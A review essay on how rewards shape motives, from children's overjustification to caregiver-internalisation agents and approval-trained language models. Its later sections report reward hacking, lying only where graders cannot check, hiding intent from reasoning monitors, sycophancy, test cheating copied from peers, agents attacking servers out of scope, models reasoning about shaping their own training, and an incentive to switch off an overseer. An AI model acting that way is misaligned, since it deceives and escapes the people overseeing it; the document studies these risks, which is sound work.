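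Lepper preferred an explanation based on self-perception, the idea that people infer their own motives partly from what they do. Suppose a child initially thinks she is equally likely to enjoy helping or not to care about it, and that she would help without a reward with probability 0.9 if she enjoyed it and 0.3 if she didn't. When she sees herself help without a reward, the probability that she enjoys it rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If she is offered a toy, she would probably help either way, say with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9, so helping raises the probability that she enjoys it only to 51%. A surprise toy arrives after she has already helped, so the probability stays at 75%, which is consistent with the result for the children who got a surprise certificate.

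This account is hard to apply to toddlers, since few psychologists would say that a 20-month-old reasons about the causes of her own behavior. Warneken and Tomasello suggest a simpler explanation, that a child offered rewards may come to see the activity as a means to a better end.

A more deflationary explanation is contrast. After several cubes, no cube is a disappointment, and a disappointed child helps less for a while, with no lasting change in what she cares about. The timing of most experiments makes this hard to dismiss, because the toddlers' test came straight after the rewards ended. But Lepper's children had one to two weeks to get over any disappointment, and those who got the surprise certificate had lost exactly the same prize. In the toddler experiment, praise stopped as abruptly as the cubes did and helping did not fall significantly, although praise may simply have been worth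 less to the children than a jingling machine. Contrast cannot explain the blood donors at all. Their willingness fell while the payment was still on offer. (They may instead have worried about looking mercenary, which is different again from losing a motive.)

More than one of these processes is probably at work. The difference between them matters for judging whether an outside reward changes what someone cares about. Contrast would leave the original motive intact, while the other two accounts imply that something in the person's relation to the activity has changed.

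### Praise and money in the brain

Brain imaging might separate the accounts, or at least show whether praise and money act on the same parts of the brain. *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2008) scanned 19 people as they gained money and as they gained a good reputation. Both rewards activated overlapping parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that responds to rewards. Later studies also found overlap. In *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing*, 20 people showed activity in the dorsal striatum while they waited for either kind of reward. *Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward*, a study of psychosis, found that social and monetary incentives activated a shared network that included the ventral striatum.

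This supports the view that social approval is a real reward to the brain and not merely useful information. It doesn't show that approval and money are interchangeable. Each point in a brain scan averages the activity of many neurons, and two rewards can activate the same region but still have different lasting effects.

Kou Murayama and colleagues (2010) had people play a game of stopping a watch at exactly five seconds. They reported that the striatum and midbrain of paid players responded more strongly to success than those of unpaid players during the paid period, and less strongly once payment stopped. *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards*, by Albrecht, Abeler and colleagues (2014), compared payment with praise. In the scanner, 64 adults looked for small differences between pairs of pictures, in three rounds of 40 puzzles. In the middle round, one group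 earned a euro for each correct answer, another saw the words "Very well done! Way to go!", and a control group saw only whether they were right. Albrecht and colleagues also found a stronger response during payment, but no drop afterwards. In the praise group, the response to success was stronger than in the control group after the praise had ended.

The pattern for praise looks like the reverse of overjustification, but the behavioural results give it little support. The groups did not differ reliably in how many puzzles they solved or how much fun they reported, and the praised group gave the lowest average rating for fun. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that the puzzles may not have been enjoyable enough for money to reduce that enjoyment. Their participants also had to keep working through the last round, whereas Lepper's children could stop using the markers, so the number of correct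 answers may have been the wrong measure of motivation. Participants were praised for their skill at spotting a missing red bar, so the results are not direct evidence about praise for kindness.

### From compliance to values of one's own

Outside rewards can also help people develop motives of their own. Self-determination theory, which includes Deci and Ryan's account of autonomy, describes how people internalise others' standards, a process Deci and Ryan divide into stages. Take a boy who shares his sweets. Under external regulation, he shares because his mother will scold him otherwise. Under introjection, he shares to avoid guilt or to feel proud, even when she is out of the room. (The AI researcher Steven Byrnes traces this kind of pride to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward.) With identification, he shares because he thinks fairness matters. With integration, fairness fits with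 his other values and is part of his sense of who he is.

Even integrated motives count as extrinsic on this scale, because the boy shares for the sake of fairness and not because he enjoys handing over sweets. Including such motives helps the theory explain social behaviour. Much of what people admire in one another, such as sitting up with a sick relative, isn't enjoyable, and a theory that included only enjoyment and outside rewards couldn't account for it.

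Ryan and Deci hold that people internalise a standard more fully when they feel close to those who teach it, can meet it, and have some choice about it. A promised toy does little to create any of these conditions, while praise may help with the first two. Their theory therefore predicts that rewards can strengthen or weaken a motive, depending on how people give them. The stages describe people's reasons for acting, but they don't specify what a child's brain has to store for the child to follow a mother's standard in her absence. Researchers use computational models of internalisation to study that mechanism.

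### Whether payment would undermine a machine's motives

A standard reinforcement learner adds up its rewards. Suppose an agent has a built-in social reward of 1 for helping and has already learned that helping is worth 1. Someone then starts giving it a toy, also worth 1, each time it helps. At the learning rate of one tenth used earlier, five rewarded acts raise the agent's estimate to 1.41. After the toys stop, nine more acts of help lower the estimate to 1.16, and it keeps falling towards 1 but never below it. An agent that never received toys has an estimate of 1 throughout. The rewarded agent should therefore help at least as often as the unrewarded one at every stage, which is the opposite of what the toddlers did.

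A plain learner can imitate the effect in one way. If it treats "helping with a cube on offer" and "helping with no cube in sight" as separate situations, agents in the silent group get five rounds of practice at unpaid helping and agents in the cube group get none. An agent in the cube group that had not yet learned that helping is rewarding would then help less than the silent group once the cubes were gone, without having lost any motivation to help. This is a poor explanation of the toddlers' behavior, since they helped readily from the start, but it could mislead anyone running the experiment on machines.

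Real undermining requires an additional mechanism, and each psychological account implies a different one. The contrast account requires a reward function that scores each outcome against recent ones, so that an unpaid act after several paid ones registers as a loss. The self-perception account requires the agent to have a model of its own motives, which it updates from its behaviour and uses to decide what to do. The autonomy account requires a reward term that falls when someone else's payments determine what the agent does. Designers rarely have a reason to include any of these mechanisms, and an agent without them can receive outside rewards on top of a built-in social motive with no damage to that motive when the rewards end. The human experiments are therefore weak evidence for or against undermining in machines.

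Direct tests in artificial agents are scarce, though the vocabulary is more widely used. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) borrows from self-determination theory to sort methods for training language models into those in which the agent internalises a model that evaluates behaviour and those that align its behaviour directly with people's preferences. Applying this classification does not require showing that a motive changed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) uses the word "overjustification" for a different problem, in which human raters see only part of what an AI system does. In this sense, a system overjustifies if it makes raters less likely to underrate its work but does worse at the real task as a result. An example would be a cleaning robot that spends half its time displaying clean rooms.

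A proper test would start with two copies of a system that already helps without reward. Researchers would reward one copy for helping and train the other for just as long without that reward. They would then compare how much the copies help after the reward ends, while both are still learning. Asking a chatbot to imagine being paid for a hobby would be much easier, but it would be weaker evidence because the chatbot's training text includes fifty years of writing about overjustification. It could describe the effect whether or not a reward had ever weakened one of its own motives.

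## How an agent can carry on others' rewards when they are gone

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, proposed a way for a learner to internalise a caregiver's standards and tested it in simulated agents. While a caregiver is present, the agent learns to predict which of its actions the caregiver will reward. After the caregiver leaves, the agent generates the predicted rewards itself and keeps learning from them.

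An earlier system, TAMER, contained part of this idea. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built agents that model a human trainer's feedback and choose whichever action the model scores highest, whether or not the trainer is still there. A TAMER agent does not add up future rewards, because its designers assume that an attentive trainer has already taken the later effects of each action into account. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent does add them up, so its caregiver can reward just the final outcome and leave the agent to work out how to reach it.

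### A caregiver who can leave

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner add a caregiver to the usual formal picture of states, actions and rewards. The caregiver does nothing except give social rewards, each of which is a single number, positive for approval and negative for disapproval. A variable P equals 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when the caregiver is absent. The agent learns to maximise the discounted sum of

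U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the extrinsic reward from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the reward from the agent's internal model. The caregiver's departure switches off Rₛ and switches on Rᵢ.

To train the internal model, the agent stores the social rewards it receives, along with the states and actions that earned them. A neural network learns to predict the reward from the state and action by minimizing the mean squared error. Most actions earn no social reward, so a network that always predicted zero would usually be right. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner therefore balance each batch of training examples across rewards of different sizes.

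In the earlier example of praise for sharing, the child's estimate of the value of sharing starts at 1 and falls towards zero once the praise stops. If an internal model supplies a reward of 1 for each unpraised act of sharing, the estimate stays at 1. If the model predicts a reward of only 0.8, the estimate falls only towards 0.8.

### Learning on the grid

In the main experiments, the agent is an arrow on a 5×5 grid that also contains a green goal square and three obstacles, all in random positions. The agent can turn 90 degrees on the spot or move forward one square. Each episode lasts 20 steps, and an agent that reaches the goal early gets a new grid. The caregiver gives a reward of 0.4 when the agent reaches the green square. Moving forward gives a reward of −0.045, which is the only extrinsic reward.

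While the caregiver is present, an agent that reaches the goal in four forward moves earns 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22, ignoring discounting. Without the caregiver, the same trip loses 0.18 and turning on the spot has no penalty, so a plain learner's best policy is never to move forward. When the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, the number of goals the plain learner reached quickly fell to zero. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner call this unlearning, although the agent was also responding correctly to its new rewards. An agent with an internal model kept reaching the goal as often as one whose caregiver stayed for all 12,000 episodes.

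An agent could keep its old behaviour simply by no longer learning. An internal model is more useful in unfamiliar situations. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle and tested them on grids with five. One agent kept its old policy and stopped learning, another practised on the new grids with rewards from its internal model, and a third practised there with the caregiver's true rewards. Over ten runs, the agent that practised with its internal model did significantly better than the one that kept its old policy. Its results did not differ significantly from those of the agent given the true rewards, though a small difference could easily go undetected in ten runs.

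The internal model can transfer better than the policy because it only has to evaluate one action in one state, while the policy has to get a whole sequence of moves right. When the number of obstacles changes, the route to the green square changes too, but stepping onto the square still earns 0.4.

### When the internal model is wrong

The internal model's error on new examples fell about tenfold each time the number of stored rewards doubled. To see what happens when learning from the caregiver is incomplete, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the model on one twelfth of the usual data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose while the number of goals it reached fell. The agent had learned to move in loops that earned internal reward without reaching the green square. This is a form of reward hacking in which the agent exploits errors in its own model of what the caregiver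 rewarded.

Small errors in the predicted reward can lead the agent to ignore its goals, because they can add up over an episode. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a reward of 0.05 for turning on the spot. An agent that turns for all 20 steps collects a predicted reward of 1 before discounting, more than the 0.8 it would get for reaching two goals.

More data will not always prevent loops. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's caregiver is a program that rewards only success, whereas people often reward progress too. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) used models of the feedback that 19 people had given while teaching an agent to drive a simulated car up a hill, and trained new agents to maximise the predicted feedback. When the agents weighted future rewards the same as immediate ones, they performed as badly as possible with all 19 models. Knox and Stone watched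 agents trained on five of the models, and each was repeating a loop. Reaching the goal would have ended the episode, and the agent would have received no more positive feedback.

The 19 trainers may have praised individual steps more because they had taught agents that attended only to immediate reward. But in a second experiment, where the agents looked further ahead while people trained them, success again fell as the agents gave more weight to the future. Knox and Stone largely solved the problem in a simple grid by sending the agent back to the start each time it reached the goal, which meant that success no longer cut off later rewards. So even an accurate model of a generous parent could mislead an agent, depending on how the agent's task is set up.

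Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also propose that a learner should become independent when one more social reward would improve its internal model too little to justify the caregiver's effort and the delay to the learner's independence. Because each doubling of the number of rewards cuts the error tenfold, returns diminish sharply. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 rewards removes 90% of the error, and the next 10,000 remove only about another 7% of the original amount.

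### Clearing a path for someone else

In a further experiment, the caregiver rewards the learning agent when another player, a green arrow, reaches its goal. The green player walks to its goal whenever a path is open and otherwise stands still. A boulder blocks its path at the start of every episode, but the agent can pick up the boulder and put it down elsewhere.

After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, an agent without an internal model stopped helping, while an agent with one kept helping in newly generated grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that this may correspond to the "warm glow" people feel when they act altruistically. The evidence is weaker than for the solo task, since it comes from three runs, and even the successful agents got the green player to its goal fewer than 0.4 times per episode on average.

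After the caregiver leaves, the agent's reward resembles the comfort term that a designer might write by hand. The agent's own program computes it from what happens to the other player, and the caregiver can no longer withhold it. Unlike with a handwritten term, the agent learned from the caregiver which outcomes to reward. The experiment could not test whether the agent would put the other player's interests ahead of what the caregiver had rewarded, because the two always coincided.

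The caregiver could easily reward something other than the intended goal. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a caregiver might more naturally reward the agent for moving the boulder out of the way, since its part in helping is then over. Their agent would learn that moving boulders was the goal, and might keep moving them when nobody was stuck. A child could avoid this mistake by asking what the caregiver meant by the praise, but the simulated agent can't, because it treats each reward as a number to predict.

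### The comparison with a chatbot's reward model

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare their internal model to the reward models that developers use to train chatbots from human feedback. In both cases, one network learns to predict approval and another learns from those predictions, so prediction errors can cause faulty behaviour. Chatbot developers often add a penalty for straying too far from the language model's original behaviour, according to *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026). The feedback also differs in that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's caregiver scores each action with a number, whereas human raters often compare pairs of answers.

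The internal model is part of the agent, so the agent keeps it when the caregiver leaves. A chatbot's reward model stays with the developer, who may not have trained it. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, an existing open reward model generates all the rewards for this kind of training. The recipe uses the prompts from a collection of human preference data but not the preferences. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) is closer to the story of the caregiver and child, because its reward models learn from transcripts of real caregivers responding to children. These reward models are then frozen and used to fine-tune child-like language models, so the source of reward is still outside the learner.

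The two kinds of model also operate at different times. The period after the caregiver leaves corresponds to the part of a chatbot's training in which the language model learns from predicted approval, not to the chatbot's release. A released chatbot has fixed parameters, so it is most like the agent with the frozen policy, which coped with some unfamiliar grids but could not improve through practice. A chatbot that kept learning after release would need a continuing source of reward. An internal model could provide one, but any errors in it would continue to affect the chatbot's behaviour.

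### What the designer has to build in

The grid experiments show that outside reward can shape behaviour even after it ends. The caregiver gives the agent a goal that it pursues in grids the caregiver never saw. This works only because Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built the agent to learn from social reward and to form an internal model of it. They assume that learners are socially motivated, so they include Rₛ in U. If they left it out, the caregiver's approval would have no effect on what the agent learns to do. The effect also disappears soon after the caregiver leaves if the agent has no internal model of the reward.

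Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) used a similar combination in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Their agents learn to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved and have a built-in motivation to punish in line with the group. Groups containing these agents developed social norms.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes an agent that lacked the necessary motivation. In a simulated society of language-model agents, one received 54 of the 57 sanctions in the study and kept committing crimes. Its profile instructed it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a penalty.

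*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) challenges the idea that social approval must be a built-in numerical reward. In this theory, agents learn from their surroundings which signals count as approval or disapproval, and they can learn norms by watching others being sanctioned, so a designer may not need to specify what disapproval looks like. But the agent must still be disposed to change its behaviour in response, a disposition that the agent with 54 sanctions lacked.

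Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent must also distinguish an absent caregiver from a silent one. If the caregiver stays but stops giving rewards, P remains 1, the internal reward has no effect, and the agent unlearns the behaviour. TAMER, by contrast, leaves its model unchanged when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may be distracted or already satisfied. Warneken and Tomasello's toddlers mostly kept helping after the praise stopped, even though the experimenter was still there. They probably had other motives for helping, but their behaviour does not support the idea that internalised rewards operate only when the caregiver is away.

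All of Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's evidence comes from simulations, but there is separate evidence that animals can acquire new rewards. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) cites an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a cue came before sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar water unappealing by giving it to the rats with a chemical that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever to produce the cue, which suggests that the cue had become rewarding in itself. The experiment does not show how long such a reward lasts without support, or whether a parent's approval can create one.

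### Competing rewards and a teacher's mistakes

The grid contains nothing that competes seriously with the internalised reward. If turning on the spot had given a reward of 0.1 per step, an agent could have collected 2 in an episode by ignoring the goal, and would have had little reason to seek it even with the caregiver present. Balogh (2026) studied this kind of competition in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" towards people. Balogh argues that a machine must first learn to care, and has a "mother" network raise a "child" network in a small simulated world where people ask for water.

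The child can bring water and receive thanks worth 3, or neglect the request and continue with a task of its own. If neglect carries a fixed penalty, the child prefers it once the task's reward exceeds 3 plus the penalty. Even a penalty of 1,000 fails when the reward exceeds 1,003. Balogh instead uses a veto. The child learns from the mother to judge how much harm each action would do to others. The program then rules out unacceptable actions, and the child chooses among the rest according to its own reward. When every available action does some harm, the program allows only the least harmful.

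Balogh proves that this arrangement can preserve care after the mother leaves, however large the child's own reward becomes. The proof assumes that the child correctly predicts the possible results of its actions and that its learned judgements and the veto remain protected. In a test where the child learned its judgements from consequences, one run in five still produced avoidable harm. The veto does not protect the mother. When Balogh gave the child a way to switch her off, it had an incentive to do so if the thanks were worth less than about 0.82 times the reward for a step of its own task. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent never faces this choice because it cannot control when its caregiver leaves.

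Balogh also tested what happens when the mother teaches a rule that is too cautious in one respect and too permissive in another. A child with a frozen copy of her judgements kept both faults, while a child that went on learning from what happened to the people asking for water corrected both. When the child's own reward also shaped its judgements, it corrected the excessive caution but exploited the permissive part in four runs out of five. In the boulder task, the internal model is likewise a fixed copy of the caregiver's rewards. If the caregiver had rewarded something that harmed the green player, the agent could not have learned from the player that this was a mistake.

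## What agents trained on approval come to want

Language models learn from approval on a far larger scale than simulated agents with a caregiver. Researchers can also read a model's written reasoning and change its beliefs about what earns reward. This makes language models the best available evidence on whether an agent that earns approval for honesty comes to value honesty or approval, a question that experiments with children leave open.

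A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, with two main sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model of the kind described earlier. When raters compare pairs of answers, it learns a score r for each answer that predicts their choices:

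P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1 point higher than B, the predicted chance that raters prefer A is about 73%. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program assigns the score, for instance by running tests on code the model wrote. Researchers call whatever produces the score, whether a reward model or a program, the grader.

In one common method, the model answers the same prompt several times, and the training program compares each answer's score with the average. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, for an average of 0.5. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely, and has little effect on the second. The training program uses the scores only to adjust the model's parameters, and the model does not normally see them, so reward can shape a model that has no concept of reward.

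### Reinforcer or target

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues from this mechanism that trained agents will not, in general, want reward. In Turner's example, someone goes out for pizza with friends, and the taste triggers a reward signal in the brain. The signal strengthens the thoughts that led to the pizza, such as "the shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends", but doesn't create thoughts about reward. Similarly, if a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot is mostly processing information about rubbish at the time, so the reward strengthens that processing. A robot that later discovers the button has little reason to press it, because doing so would leave the rubbish on the floor and train the robot to press buttons.

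Turner argues that training can favour agents that get reward without making them want it, just as evolution favoured reproductive success without producing people who want that above all else. Training also favours wanting anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours wanting reward, wanting to reach the goal and wanting to reach red things.

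This reply shows that agents need not come to want reward, but it doesn't show that they are unlikely to. Much depends on what the agent is already thinking about when it receives reward. Turner left open how pretraining would affect the argument, and the effect could be large. A language model has read about graders and reward before it receives any reward, so training can strengthen thoughts about them from the start. Unlike thinking about rhyme, which helps only with poems, thinking about what the grader will check may help with essays, mathematics and code.

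Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) extends the idea of reward as a target. A motive is "fit" if training and selection by the developer tend to preserve it. A fitness-seeker is an AI that aims to be selected, or aims at something that leads almost directly to selection. One kind wants a high reward for its whole current task. A second wants each action to earn as much subsequent reward as possible. A third wants to be the model that the developer deploys, even if that means getting less reward.

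Suppose a chatbot can flatter a user for a score of 10 or give candid criticism for a score of 6, and it knows that the developer will withdraw a model that flatters. The chatbot will flatter if it wants reward on the current task, but it will be candid if it wants to stay deployed or if it cares about the user. Nobody could tell whether it wanted to stay deployed or cared about the user until candour stopped helping it stay in use.

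Redwood Research considers all of these motives about as plausible as reward-seeking. Each is a single simple goal that works throughout training. None requires the extra reasoning of a schemer, an AI that seeks selection only as a means to some later end. That reasoning might gradually disappear if training never used it. Redwood also suggests that a model might instead have many narrower motives that together happen to earn high reward. Redwood is arguing about what training could favour, and considers fitness-seekers far from certain to arise.

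### Lying and getting caught lying

An agent could learn the wrong lesson about honesty even if it doesn't want reward for its own sake. Byrnes (2025) argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that under behaviour-only rewards, which depend only on visible actions and the state of the world, the learner can't distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying. RLHF is an example of such a reward, because its reward model reads only text.

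Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, and its grader can check 90 of the answers. An honest answer earns 1 point, and a lie the grader catches earns −5. A lie the grader misses earns 2, because it sounds more impressive than the truth.

| Policy | 90 questions the grader can check | 10 questions it cannot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always be honest | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Always lie | −450 | 20 | −430 |
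| Lie only when the grader cannot check | 90 | 20 | 110 |

Making the penalty ten times larger affects only the chatbot that always lies. Better checking helps more, but if the grader could check 99 of the questions, selective lying would still outscore honesty by 101 to 100. A chatbot that values honesty and one that only avoids getting caught give the same answers and earn the same rewards on questions the grader can check, but the second earns more on the rest. To reverse this, the reward would have to depend on something other than the answers, such as what the chatbot intended.

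Byrnes goes much further and concludes that such an agent will eventually scheme, acting cooperatively while looking for opportunities to do serious harm. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and allies, so an agent that minds only getting caught would take them by force or fraud if it could do so safely. Byrnes admits that this step is not conclusive, because reinforcement learning does not always find the strategy that earns the most reward. He is mainly concerned with future AI that learns as the human brain does, and he extends the argument to language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. He thinks people differ because their innate social drives, two of which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, respond to thoughts as well as actions.

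The example in the table supports the first conclusion but not the second. It shows that an agent can earn reward by deceiving its grader when the reward is imperfect and based only on behaviour. It does not show that the agent will discover this, or that an agent that tells small lies when unobserved would also seize power when unobserved.

### Objections to the argument

Byrnes argues that an agent can learn "be honest unless nobody can check", even though "be honest" is a simpler rule and learning algorithms often favour simple rules. He says they readily learn exceptions that increase reward. For example, a game-playing program can learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. Simplicity could determine which rule the agent learns if it had no evidence either way, he says, but the agent will have seen for itself that undetected violations bring more reward.

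That reply holds only if the agent has tried them. In the example, the chatbot can discover the extra 10 points only by lying on a question the grader cannot check. If pretraining and early training have made it honest, it may rarely do so, and training cannot strengthen an act that never occurs. Pretraining therefore matters more to the argument than simplicity does. Byrnes accepts that pretraining currently supplies most of a language model's competence and much of its good behaviour, but he expects its influence to weaken as developers use more RLVR. How fast that happens is an empirical question, and several of the character experiments later in this section bear on it.

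RLHF also has a good record, since developers have used it for years without producing chatbots that want to stage coups. Byrnes thinks this is partly because the method is weak. He says it makes models more polite and relevant but adds little ability, and it works only because developers limit how far it can change the model. Raters also judge each answer by itself, so a plan whose benefits come much later gets no reward. He thinks RLVR's record is already worse, since models trained with it have often lied and cheated.

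Newer evidence supports Byrnes on that point. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's servers, even though the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. But people noticed this misbehavior, and Byrnes says that obvious lies are not the failure he predicts, because developers know how to train those away.

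A reward based on an agent's thoughts might fail in the same way as one based on its behaviour. Any instrument that reads thoughts will make mistakes, and the agent could learn to think in ways that exploit those mistakes. Something like this has happened with written reasoning. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect cheating on coding tasks by reading models' reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, models under strong training pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent.

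Written reasoning is an imperfect test of this objection, because it is text that the model produces and not a direct reading of its internal state. But Byrnes himself thinks that curiosity, a reward that depends on an agent's internal state, makes AI harder to align. He also says that his essay does not explain in detail how the pessimistic argument breaks down for human social drives. So his reason to distrust behaviour-only rewards is not yet a reason to trust rewards that depend on internal state. An agent that could control the internal signal could exploit it much as the chatbot exploits questions that nobody can check.

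### Pleasing the user and pleasing the grader

The most familiar side effect of training on approval is sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues found it in all five of the AI assistants they tested. They also found that people comparing answers for RLHF were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, so the training had partly rewarded sycophancy.

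Sycophancy alone doesn't reveal whether a model has a habit of agreeing, aims to please the user, or aims to please the grader. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately built a model that aims to please the grader. They first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents, including news stories and paper abstracts, that described 52 mistakes reward models supposedly make. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the 52.

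The model also began to exploit the other five, for which it had never earned a reward. It even exploited mistakes it first learned about from the prompt. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models gave higher scores to answers with code blocks. When asked about an unrelated article on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a code block. It was less likely to adopt preferences that the articles attributed to other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers, so it had not simply become more suggestible. Models given only the later training, without the invented documents, showed much less of this behaviour.

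Training on approval can therefore produce an aim broader than the habits that were rewarded. But Marks and colleagues gave the model the knowledge it needed and many rewards for using it, so their result does not show how often such an aim arises by accident.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for the same aim in models that nobody had designed to have it. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader behaves like one that follows the developer. To separate the two, the researchers changed the beliefs of two copies of a model by training each on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise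 to be honest.

The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later snapshot broke its promise about as often in the 87% condition as it had before reading any documents. But it kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also read that the company's leadership wanted the task finished. Its honesty depended mostly on what it thought would earn reward. The same pattern appeared in harmless matters of coding style, where the model generally became more sensitive to the grader's preferences over the run, while its sensitivity to other authorities changed little.

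This resembles the earlier test of a child who must choose between comforting a playmate unseen and doing a showy favour in front of a parent, and the later snapshot chose the equivalent of the showy favour. Højmark and colleagues limit the result to the coding tasks they used, and models that have had safety training may behave differently. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some further purpose. Even so, beliefs about reward were guiding the model's choices by the end of the run, which is hard to reconcile with the view that reward only reinforces whatever the model was already doing.

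### How the meaning of a reward affects the lesson

Rewarding one kind of misconduct can encourage others. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more likely to sabotage work and feign good behaviour, though training had not directly rewarded either. Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Reversing the preferences of the grader and the rival authority shifted the ordinary model's behaviour towards what the grader preferred by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for a version that had learned to cheat for reward.

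MacDiarmid's group also found that if the instructions during training say that cheating is acceptable on the task, the model still learns to cheat, but its behaviour elsewhere deteriorates much less. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Models with and without permission get the same rewards for the same acts, but the model with permission is following instructions, while the other is breaking rules. This resembles the self-perception account of overjustification, in which the circumstances of an act also affect what the actor can learn from it, so a child who helps for a toy learns less about her own motives than one who helps for nothing.

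Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation as a partial remedy that can leave undesirable effects. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that models that had read documents describing cheating as acceptable still developed the wider misconduct once they learned to cheat. Permission may work better when it is given with the task than when the model has only read about it.

A model that understands its training could also try to influence what it learns. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a language model that Apollo Research was testing. In tests that did not mention training, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its answer. It sometimes noted that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, or considered what kind of agent it wanted to be.

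In the examples Højmark and Newman give, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. They warn that a model with bad goals could protect those in the same way, by behaving well until training was over. Their best guess is that GLM-5.3's habit grew out of reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. Such reasoning can be elaborate and wrong. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience.

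If reasoning of this kind affects what a model does, the model's existing goals help determine which actions it takes, and so which actions reward can strengthen. Højmark and Newman's examples show that a model can produce this reasoning without prompting. They are weaker evidence that the reasoning controls the model's actions, since a model's written reasoning does not always reflect the causes of its behaviour.

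### When a peer's cheating wins approval

Approval can also change a model's behavior without training. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each a released language model with fixed parameters. The agents worked on programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated.

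Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, labelled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of the models Vaid tested were susceptible, but to different degrees. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

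Vaid suggests that acceptance works as permission, much as people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. Some of the evidence is strong. Single agents whose record was empty, so that they saw no cheat, cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions said that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, and in 4 of 68 when that sentence was left out. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

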